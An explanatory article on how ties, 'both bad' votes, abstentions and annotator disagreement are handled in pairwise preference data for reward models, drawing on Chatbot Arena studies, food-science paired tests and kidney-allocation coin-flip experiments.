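# Ties, abstentions and annotator disagreement in pairwise preference data for reward models

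## Pairwise preference data and the possible verdicts on two answers

Pairwise preference data are records of which of two answers a person thought better. Chatbot developers collect them by showing an annotator a prompt with two answers and asking for a verdict. They use the verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will like, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a program that only continues text into a useful assistant. In the usual mathematics behind RLHF, every verdict is a choice of one answer over the other. But annotators often think that the two answers are equally good or that both are bad, or they can't tell how the two compare.

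### From one comparison to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data keep only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, so they don't record whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution.

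Comparisons are practical because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. Writing one takes skill and time, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer.

A reward model learns from these records to give any answer a single score. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Because the model takes the prompt and the answer together as input, it can score answers that no annotator saw, which reduces the number of human judgments needed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

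Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing the score too hard tends to exploit flaws in the reward model without producing better answers. The score is the only information this stage has about which answers are better, so anything the verdicts didn't convey is missing here too.

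### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from verdicts to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly always they use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of answer A to a given prompt, and $r(B)$ for the score of answer B. The model gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

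$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the reward margin, $r(A) - r(B)$. At a margin of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer is preferred 73% of the time at a margin of 1, 88% at 2, and about 95% at 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. They also adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make mistakes when one option is far better.

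Training consists of choosing scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair the reward model incurs a loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{preferred answer beats rejected answer})$$

and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. Suppose the current margin is 1 in favour of A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is correspondingly larger. Now suppose that 100 people judge this one pair and 73 choose A. Taken by itself, the pair has its lowest loss at a margin of almost exactly 1, where the pulls from the two camps balance. If the 100 people split evenly, the best margin is zero. The size of a margin therefore reflects how often verdicts go each way. Nobody has to report how strongly they feel.

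Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each answer as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. It then puts the difference between the two answers' scores into the same Bradley–Terry formula.

The model has only two outcomes, a win for A and a win for B. Their probabilities add up to 1, which leaves none for a tie, though later statistical models add a tie as a third outcome. The model also scores all answers on a single scale. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Because any two numbers on a scale are either equal or in order, the fitted scores will put one answer above the other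 or set them level, whatever the annotator thought of them.

### Four relations between two options

A person's own view of two answers may not fit on such a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that philosophers who study the logic of preference commonly start from a single notion, "at least as good as", and use it to define the others. Asking a person whether A is at least as good as B, and whether B is at least as good as A, gives four possible combinations of yes-or-no replies.

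| A at least as good as B? | B at least as good as A? | The person's relation | Scores that express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better | A's score is higher |
| No | Yes | A is worse | A's score is lower |
| Yes | Yes | Equally good (indifference) | The scores are equal |
| No | No | Incomparable | None |

Indifference is easiest to see when two answers are nearly identical. If one answer reads "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president of South Africa" and the other "South Africa's president is Cyril Ramaphosa", few people would prefer either. Any improvement the reader notices in one of them, such as the addition of the date he took office for someone who wants it, would make that answer the better one.

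Suppose instead that someone pastes in their first short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. One answer is blunt and accurate. It says no, names the scene where the plot breaks and points out the unconvincing dialogue. The other is kind and vague, praising the effort and suggesting that another look might not hurt. Many annotators will easily prefer one or the other. But an annotator may find no way to weigh accuracy against kindness, and so judge that neither answer is better and that they are not equally good either. For that annotator, the two answers are incomparable.

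Incomparability can look like simple indecision, which can have more ordinary causes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four relations as the possible outcomes of a comparison and traces incomparability to two sources. One is a conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. The other is missing information, an ambiguous request or some irrationality in the person judging. An annotator who has only skimmed the short story, for example, might be able to rank the two answers easily after reading it properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes three kinds of gaps in a person's preferences: those that knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close. Its example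 of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse.

Some philosophers, including Chang (2002) in *The Possibility of Parity*, add a further relation called parity. Two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good, as is perhaps true of Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. Terms vary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two items "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equal, and reserves "incomparable" for items that have no positive relation, not even parity.

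Completeness is the assumption that the bottom row of the table never occurs, so that a person always ranks one of two options above the other or finds them equal. Economics and standard decision theory mostly take it for granted, and the Bradley–Terry model builds it in by placing all options on a single scale. Doubts about it date from the start of modern utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern included it in their axioms but disputed it themselves, as Drago and colleagues note, and *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without it. People also often have no need of complete preferences: someone who may take one of five objects, and knows which one they like best, has no reason to rank the other four. Annotators, however, have to judge whichever two answers they are given, including pairs in which they would have wanted neither.

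Chang describes "epistemicists", who defend completeness by holding that in hard cases one option is better or the two are equal, even if nobody can find out which. But if they are right about the value of the options, an undecided annotator still has no ranking to report, and reward models learn from what annotators report.

### The label and the state of mind

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an annotator forced to choose between incomparable answers will appear less than fully rational to a system that learns from the choices. The annotator may choose at random, and so may reverse the choice when the same pair comes back. This looks like inconsistency in the annotator, but it results from a badly posed question. Their account of current practice, in which the annotator must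 always choose one of the answers, is too sweeping, however. Many annotation screens let the annotator avoid picking a winner, and the difficulty is then to interpret that response.

Christiano and colleagues defined "tie" and "can't tell" more loosely in their instructions to contractors than in their paper. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and could pick a clip, press "tie" or press "can't tell". In the paper, "tie" means that the clips are equally good and "can't tell" means that the contractor is unable to compare them. In the instructions, "tie" was for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" was for clips that a contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate. For a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over and many "can't tells" where it had moved off the side of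 the screen. A contractor who pressed "tie" in those cases had probably watched two failures, while one who pressed "can't tell" was unable to see the pendulum and was not reporting a conflict of values.

Newer interfaces have the same problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair used personal details about the participant, and the other did not. Participants could mark either answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or choose "about the same". Of the 821 judgments retained, 148 (18%) were "about the same". There was no option for being unable to compare, so a participant torn between a personal answer and a plainer one would have had to choose "about the same" or invent a slight preference. Near-copies should be rare among those 148, because the researchers had selected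 pairs that differed substantially. Some participants may well have found two very different answers equally good, while others may have been torn or tired, and the label does not distinguish between these cases.

A written reason can give more information than a button click. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Standard reward models don't take these justifications as input, and developers often discard tied or skipped pairs before training.

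### One person and many

The verdicts so far have come from one person, but preference datasets pool verdicts from many people, who can disagree even when none of them is torn. Suppose ten annotators compare the blunt answer with the kind one, and five firmly prefer each. None of them is indifferent or finds the answers incomparable, yet the pooled count is five to five, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry margin for the pair is zero. Ten people choosing at random between two near-copies could produce the same count. So could ten people who each find the blunt and kind answers incomparable and pick one only because the interface requires a choice.

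The model cannot separate these cases because, as Liu and colleagues observe, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it does not matter who supplied which label. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled, which labels they allowed and which loss they used, and DPO has the same problem.

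Asking the same people again helps somewhat in identifying firm disagreement, since people with firm and opposite views should each repeat their verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days to judge pairs for which they had already picked a winner. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Some of the reversals may come from indifference and some from incomparability, but carelessness or a real change of mind could also produce them.

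It is therefore an open question whether annotators' labels can reveal the relation they had in mind. Indifference and incomparability are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the annotator can't name a winner. But they call for different treatment. If annotators are indifferent between two answers, a developer can let the chatbot give either one, and any noticeable improvement to one will make them prefer it. If they find the blunt answer and the kind one incomparable, equal scores would treat the two as interchangeable, and unequal scores would impose a trade-off between accuracy and kindness that none of those annotators had accepted.

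## Ties and "both bad" votes

Annotators press "tie" for several reasons. Sometimes they are indifferent in the strict sense because the two answers have the same content, as when a user asks for the capital of Australia and both chatbots reply "Canberra".

An annotator may also be indifferent because a difference is too small to notice, such as one smoother sentence in two pages of text. In statistical models of ties, the tie threshold is the size at which a difference becomes noticeable. Unnoticed differences can add up, however. A reader may have no preference between the first and second drafts of an essay, or between the second and third, and still clearly prefer the third to the first. Giving tied drafts equal scores can't represent this, because all three drafts would then have the same score.

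Two answers may also have different merits, as when one answer to a medical question is short and clear and the other is thorough. An annotator will probably press "tie" whether they think brevity and detail balance (indifference) or have no way to weigh one against the other (incomparability).

Other annotators have no interest in the question. Someone comparing two explanations of a foreign country's tax rules may not care which is better. This person is indifferent in the everyday sense but hasn't judged the answers equally good, so correcting a mistake in one of them might not change the vote. An annotator who presses "tie" just to get to the next pair hasn't judged the answers at all.

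### Winners between identical samples

Indifferent people don't always report a tie. Food scientists test this by giving people two samples of the same product and asking which they prefer. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) had 96 American and 192 Japanese participants compare six pairs of grapefruit juices, including three pairs in which both samples were the same juice. Participants could answer "no preference", but on the identical pairs only 24% of Americans and 9% of Japanese did so, while the rest chose one of the samples.

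In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues got a similar result with potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most consumers reported a preference between identical samples. Asking people how much they liked each sample, instead of which they preferred, produced slightly fewer false preferences. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues call it well established that a sizable proportion of people report a preference between identical samples.

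One likely cause is the question itself, since asking people which sample they prefer suggests that there is a difference. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using an identical pair to find and remove participants who avoid the "no preference" option. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that this often leaves only about 20–35% of the sample. When that study used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to state a preference, 80–90% could be kept. The number of ties therefore depends heavily on how the task is presented.

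Identical pairs also provide a baseline for judging real ones. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) applied this idea in a study of more than 2,000 consumers. Suppose 24% of people choose "no preference" for two identical juices and the others split evenly, 38% for each cup. If two different juices get the same percentages, the test has found no evidence of a preference, even though 76% of people named a favourite. The baseline has to come from a similar group of people, as the gap between Hasegawa and colleagues' American and Japanese participants shows.

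Someone who chooses "no preference" may still be able to tell the samples apart. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers evaluate two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks in three test formats. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any format, and some of those who did could distinguish the samples. These people may have found the samples' merits offset each other, or they may not have cared.

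Developers could run the same check on annotators by occasionally showing them one answer twice. Developers would probably get more ties than the food scientists did, because identical text is easier to spot than identical juice. Two rewordings of the same answer would make a harder test, but an annotator might have a real preference for one. Without some such check, a low rate of ties is weak evidence that annotators had a real preference on most pairs.

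### How Chatbot Arena scores a tie

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is one of the largest sources of tie votes on AI answers. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then either picks a winner or votes "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) counts about 1.8 million votes on the site between May 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both bad" votes.

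The site's operators have described the buttons in different ways. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents both "tie" and "both are bad" as options for "those who are unsure". LMArena later told visitors there was "no pressure to vote if you're unsure". A visitor who couldn't decide might press "tie" after reading the first description and leave without voting after reading the second.

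Arena uses the votes to rank models, and it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models do. But it gives each model one rating for all its answers, whereas a reward model scores every answer separately. Because the formula has no outcome for a tie, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. In terms of the loss from the previous section, each tie contributes

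$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \text{ beats } B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

This is lowest when both probabilities are 50%, so every tie pulls the two models' ratings together. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, a model that stands 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A tie gives it only 0.5, which lowers its rating and raises the opponent's. (Other statistical models, which researchers have also fitted to Arena votes, give ties a probability of their own.)

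### Ties and the strength of the models

Moving two models' ratings closer after a tie makes sense if the tie is evidence that the models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search for information and 30,000 on models that read images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each set. They describe only one kind of draw but probably included "both bad" votes, since that share is similar to the 35.7% that ties and "both bad" votes together make up in Chen and colleagues' total.

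They went through the votes in chronological order. For each vote, a rating system used the current ratings to predict a win for either model or a draw, then updated the ratings with the actual result. In a second run, the system still predicted draws but didn't update the ratings after them. If draws were good evidence about the models' strength, skipping those updates should have made the predictions worse.

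Instead, the predictions improved. Average accuracy rose by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are relative and are small in absolute terms. For example, Elo's accuracy on the image-reading models rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Dropping the same number of votes at random had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. The comparison may even have favoured the usual method, because Tang and colleagues chose the cutoff for predicting a draw while draws still updated the ratings.

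Query difficulty and subjectivity do predict draws. GPT-4.1 rated the queries in 3,000 of the text battles on both, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for queries with a difficulty of 0 (risk ratio 1.37) and 35% more likely for the most objective queries (risk ratio 1.35). The "Canberra" question is both easy and objective, and almost any model will answer it correctly.

The rating gap between two models made almost no difference. Across all 106,000 text battles, the risk ratio stayed near 1 except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where it fell only to 0.89–0.96. Arena's choice of pairs may explain part of this, because Chiang and colleagues deliberately concentrated votes on models of similar strength, leaving fewer lopsided battles in which a link could appear.

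These findings concern model ratings, which average over every kind of question. A tie between two "Canberra" replies can be an accurate judgment of the replies without showing which model is better at writing proofs. A reward model should score those two replies equally, so the study doesn't justify dropping tied pairs when training one. It also doesn't show why visitors pressed "tie", because Tang and colleagues didn't compare the answers themselves. Easy factual questions often produce answers with identical content, but voters may also find them boring.

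### "Both bad" as a verdict against a standard

A user who votes for a tie is comparing two answers with each other, while a user who votes "both bad" is judging each answer against a standard of what is acceptable. For example, if a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened (1889) and gets the answers 1890 and 1789, they may well vote "both bad" and still think 1890 is much closer.

Food researchers also have to distinguish preference from liking. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes*, a study of maize and sweet-potato dishes, notes that people may dislike both samples and still prefer one. Its participants therefore also rated the dishes on a five-point scale.

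Chen and colleagues write this as a formula. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let $r$ be the lowest quality that the voter will accept. The voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

A voter with a standard of 5 would vote "both bad" on a pair of answers with qualities 1 and 4, and also on a pair that both have quality 3. The recorded vote is the same, although the voter clearly prefers one answer in the first pair and has no preference in the second. Real voters also may not follow the formula. They can vote for the less bad answer instead, so two people with identical opinions can vote differently.

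Researchers disagree about how to score these votes. When Chen and colleagues estimate how strong each model is, they treat "both bad" like a tie, as half a win for each side. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. Counting the vote as half a win discards the fact that the voter rejected both answers. Scoring it as 0 keeps that fact, but makes the vote look like a loss to an opponent the voter also rejected.

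Collecting votes differently can avoid the problem. An NVIDIA comparison tool has separate options for a tie, two bad outputs and skipping the match, though someone who marks both outputs as bad still doesn't say which is worse. Chen and colleagues propose asking two questions about every pair: which answer is better, and whether the answers are acceptable. The Eiffel Tower user could then mark 1890 as the better answer and both answers as unacceptable.

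### A standard that moves

People's idea of an acceptable answer can also change. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues tracked how people voted on each pair of models in Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated releases or models with published weights. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so reputation couldn't affect the result.

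| Votes on the same pair of models | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, January–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The additional "both bad" votes came almost entirely from votes that would otherwise have named a winner, while the share of ties barely changed. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the "both bad" share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning. Its win rate had fallen during 2023, but Arena collected relatively few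 votes that year.

Harder questions explain little of the trend, since adjusting for the language, content and length of the prompts only reduced it from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. A changing audience doesn't explain it either. Among 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. By August 2024, a typical model on the site would score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both bad" votes had risen from 19.4% at the start to 20.6%.

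The evidence for harsher judging is strong, but the cause is less certain. The questions may have become harder in ways the log's difficulty tags miss, which can't be checked because the log contains no prompts or answers. The log also identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws without raising their standards, and the votes would look the same either way.

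Either way, a "both bad" label from 2023 doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2024, and a developer who pools them mixes two standards. Chen and colleagues suggest having people keep judging a set of unchanged models and using the trend in those votes as a correction. They tried this on 18 frequently judged models, correcting each with votes on pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average rise in "both bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

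When "both bad" votes are merged with ties, the moving standard also affects the rankings. Suppose that 64% of votes on a pair of models name a winner, that the stronger model gets two-thirds of those, and that all other votes count as half a win. The stronger model's score is then about 0.61, a lead of 75 rating points. If 14% of all votes shift from naming a winner to "both bad", roughly the rise that Chen and colleagues found in 2024, the lead shrinks to 58 points, even though the stronger model still wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner.

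## Abstaining from a comparison

Ties and "both bad" votes are still judgments about the pair. An annotator can also abstain by skipping the pair, leaving the decision for later or for someone else, or stating that the two answers can't be compared. Some surveys let annotators use a coin flip to pick the winner.

Suppose two annotators compare the blunt and the kind answer to the person with the short story. One finds the answers equally good, and the other finds them incomparable. Either could respond in any of these ways, but their reasons would differ.

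| Response | If the annotator is indifferent | If the annotator finds the answers incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the pair | Either answer will do, so choosing isn't worth the time | There is no ranking to report |
| Defers the decision | Hard to explain, since waiting gains nothing | More thought or another person might settle it |
| Asks for a coin flip | Both results are equally good | A coin settles the choice without a ranking |
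| States "I cannot compare these" | A mistake, since the annotator has compared them | An accurate report |

An annotator who is indifferent between two responses and one who cannot compare them would both accept a coin flip, so in principle the option to defer distinguishes them better. In practice, annotators usually lose nothing by deferring, so an indifferent annotator may defer too. Some experiments therefore attach a small cost to deferring. People may also abstain because they are bored or know too little about the subject.

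Labelling guides don't always separate abstaining from judging both answers to be bad. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could mark two equally good answers as a tie. Another label, "Both bad / cannot judge", covered both pairs in which both answers were wrong and pairs that nobody could judge reliably. An annotator who chose it may have rejected both answers or had no opinion of either.

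### Coin flips in a kidney survey

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what people mean when they ask for a coin flip. Participants all saw the same 15 pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. They knew each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption, and were told that a patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year. One group of 62 people could pick a patient or "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

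Allowing people to abstain can change which option wins, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 16 people must vote for X or Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. In a second vote that allows indecision, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. The same 16 people could produce both results if six of the seven undecided voters lean towards X. Splitting their votes ignores that lean, while forcing them to choose counts it as much as a firm preference.

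If people ask for a coin flip only when they would otherwise choose at random, splitting each flip evenly should reproduce the result of the forced vote. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether splitting the flips or discarding them would reproduce that result. In each pair they identified the patient with more votes, then added up the votes over all 15 pairs. The last column below gives the reward margin that a Bradley–Terry model would fit if all these votes concerned a single pair.

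| Votes | For the majority patient | For the other patient | Majority share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% | 1.62 |
| Coin flip allowed, 275 flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 89% | 2.06 |
| Coin flip allowed, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% | 1.22 |

The forced-vote result fell between the results of the other two methods and differed significantly from both (p < 0.01), although the test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient in a forced vote, so people who asked for a flip tended to lean the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

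This is good evidence that a flip is not just a random choice. It isn't evidence of incomparability, because someone whose preference falls below the tie threshold could also flip when allowed and pick the patient they slightly prefer when forced. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when it was allowed. They had presumably noticed the difference and thought it too small to decide who lives. Some may also have wanted to give both patients an equal chance, or to avoid responsibility for the result.

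In the real votes, unlike the invented ones, the same patient led in both groups on all 15 pairs. But on one pair, the group that had to pick a patient voted 54 to 6, while the group that could also choose a coin flip voted 22 to 5, and 35 people chose the coin flip, making it that group's most popular answer.

### Five explanations of indecision

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared possible reasons for flipping. After exclusions, 132 people with the coin-flip option and 132 without it each judged 40 randomly generated pairs. The researchers assumed that a person assigns a score to each possible response and usually gives the one with the highest score, with some random error:

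$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{flip}}}}{e^{S_{\text{flip}}} + e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

Each explanation defines the scores differently. The value that a person places on giving the kidney to patient A, $u(A)$, is a weighted sum of the three facts about the patient. In the explanation closest to indifference, $S_A = u(A) - u(B)$, $S_B = u(B) - u(A)$, and $S_{\text{flip}}$ is a fixed threshold $\lambda$. With a threshold of 1, the person flips 58% of the time when the patients have equal value and 27% of the time when their values differ by 2.

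The researchers fitted the formulas to half of each person's answers and tested the formulas' predictions on the other half. They excluded 26 people who never flipped, leaving 106.

| A person tends to flip when | Name in the study | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' values are close | Min-δ | 29 |
| Both patients have high value | Max-U | 22 |
| The patients' values are far apart | Max-δ | 11 |
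| Both patients have low value | Min-U | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every fact | Dom | 0 |

A small neural network, which does not explain flips, fitted another 30 people best. An ordinary choice model fitted five best, and a model of purely random answers fitted one.

No single explanation fit everyone best. The most common was that the two patients were close, but many people seem to have flipped a coin because both patients deserved the kidney. A few flipped when one patient was much better, which is hard to make sense of. The differences in fit were also small, with only 20 answers per person to learn from. The two leading explanations typically gave a person's actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three responses.

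The last explanation in the table, conflict between a patient's good and bad points, comes closest to incomparability. Its failure is only weak evidence that incomparability was rare, because the formula uses only each patient's worst comparison. Being 40 years younger can't make up for one extra drink, so the formula would not fit someone who makes most such trade-offs easily and is torn over a few. The other four explanations place both patients on a single scale of value, so they can't represent incomparability.

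Among people who had to pick a patient, the two explanations based on the difference in value also predicted answers better than the ordinary choice model. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision affects forced choices too. But part of the improvement may arise because the formulas double the effect of each weight and the fitting procedure limited how large the weights could be.

### Language models and the coin flip

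Developers often use language models instead of people to label pairs, so it matters whether the models abstain where people would. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios from the kidney survey to language models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model went through the scenarios 60 times and could choose either patient or a coin flip.

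The language models almost always picked a patient, whereas people asked for coin flips across nearly all the scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Some gap in variety is expected when many people are compared with repeated answers from one model, but that doesn't explain why most of the models hardly ever chose a coin flip on any pair.

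Dickerson and colleagues then replaced "Flip a coin" with four other options, one at a time: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Language models rarely chose any of them, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained. The options aren't interchangeable, because a person could reject "Neither patient deserves the kidney" as false and still be unable to choose.

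Training on human answers made language models abstain more often, but mostly on the wrong pairs. The researchers trained four open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining 10. Before training, none of the models ever abstained. Afterwards they abstained often, but more than 60% of their abstentions were on pairs where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to abstain on more than 75% of the pairs where the person had abstained. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people abstain for different reasons and the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting.

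These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be even more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that larger and more recent language models, such as GPT-5.1, favor one action in each moral scenario much more strongly than older ones such as Llama 2. It suggests that preference training causes this by penalizing non-committal answers. If so, training reward models without abstentions could be producing annotators that never abstain, though the study doesn't test this.

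However, some language models readily hand a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a human. The models' willingness to defer varied greatly. GPT-5-mini deferred about half the time when its prediction had a 53% chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano deferred that often even when its chance was 91%. Whether a model defers therefore depends on its general tendency to defer as well as on the pair it is comparing.

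### Pairs that a partial order leaves unranked

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether language models abstain on the right pairs, using a task that, unlike moral dilemmas, has an answer key. Four models received a list of someone's preferences among 100 items and a question about two of the items. If the person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it follows that they prefer tea to juice. If no such chain connects the two items, the list doesn't rank them, and the correct reply is that the question can't be answered.

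Each language model answered both with and without an explicit option for "not enough information to decide". The table gives the share of correct answers for lists of 150 stated preferences. The ranked pairs were difficult, connected by chains of length nine.

| Language model | Unranked pairs, no option | Unranked pairs, with option | Ranked pairs, no option | Ranked pairs, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
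| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Adding a "not enough information" option brought every model to 100% on the unranked pairs, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognized the ranked pairs reliably. Without the option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always named a winner, often by counting how many other items each one beat. With the option, it abstained on many pairs it had previously ranked correctly. If a dataset contained equal numbers of ranked and unranked pairs, and all of Claude's errors were abstentions, about 40% of its "not enough information" labels would be wrong.

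GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B instead stopped searching too early and concluded that no chain existed. When the chain had length three, all four models ranked the pair correctly every time. A language model can therefore abstain because a comparison is too hard for it, even when the information it needs is available.

In another task, the models compared bundles, such as sushi and tiramisu against burgers and jambalaya, given only a ranking of the individual dishes. When neither bundle was better item by item, the ranking couldn't settle which one the person preferred. In 80–100% of cases the models chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. A developer who used these labels would train a reward model on a trade-off that the person never made.

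All these questions are about missing information. The person whose preferences are listed may firmly prefer one of two unranked items but not have said so. A language model that passes the test can detect when a ranking doesn't follow from the information it has, but it may still fail to detect when a person is torn between two items.

### Whether an abstain button invites low effort

A common worry about abstain buttons is that annotators will use them to avoid work. Someone paid by the pair can press the button without reading, and the developer loses a verdict that a little more thought would have produced. Christiano and colleagues, for example, left pairs marked "can't tell" out of training. The risk of careless abstention is probably greater with unpaid chatbot users, because companies can monitor the annotators they hire, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out.

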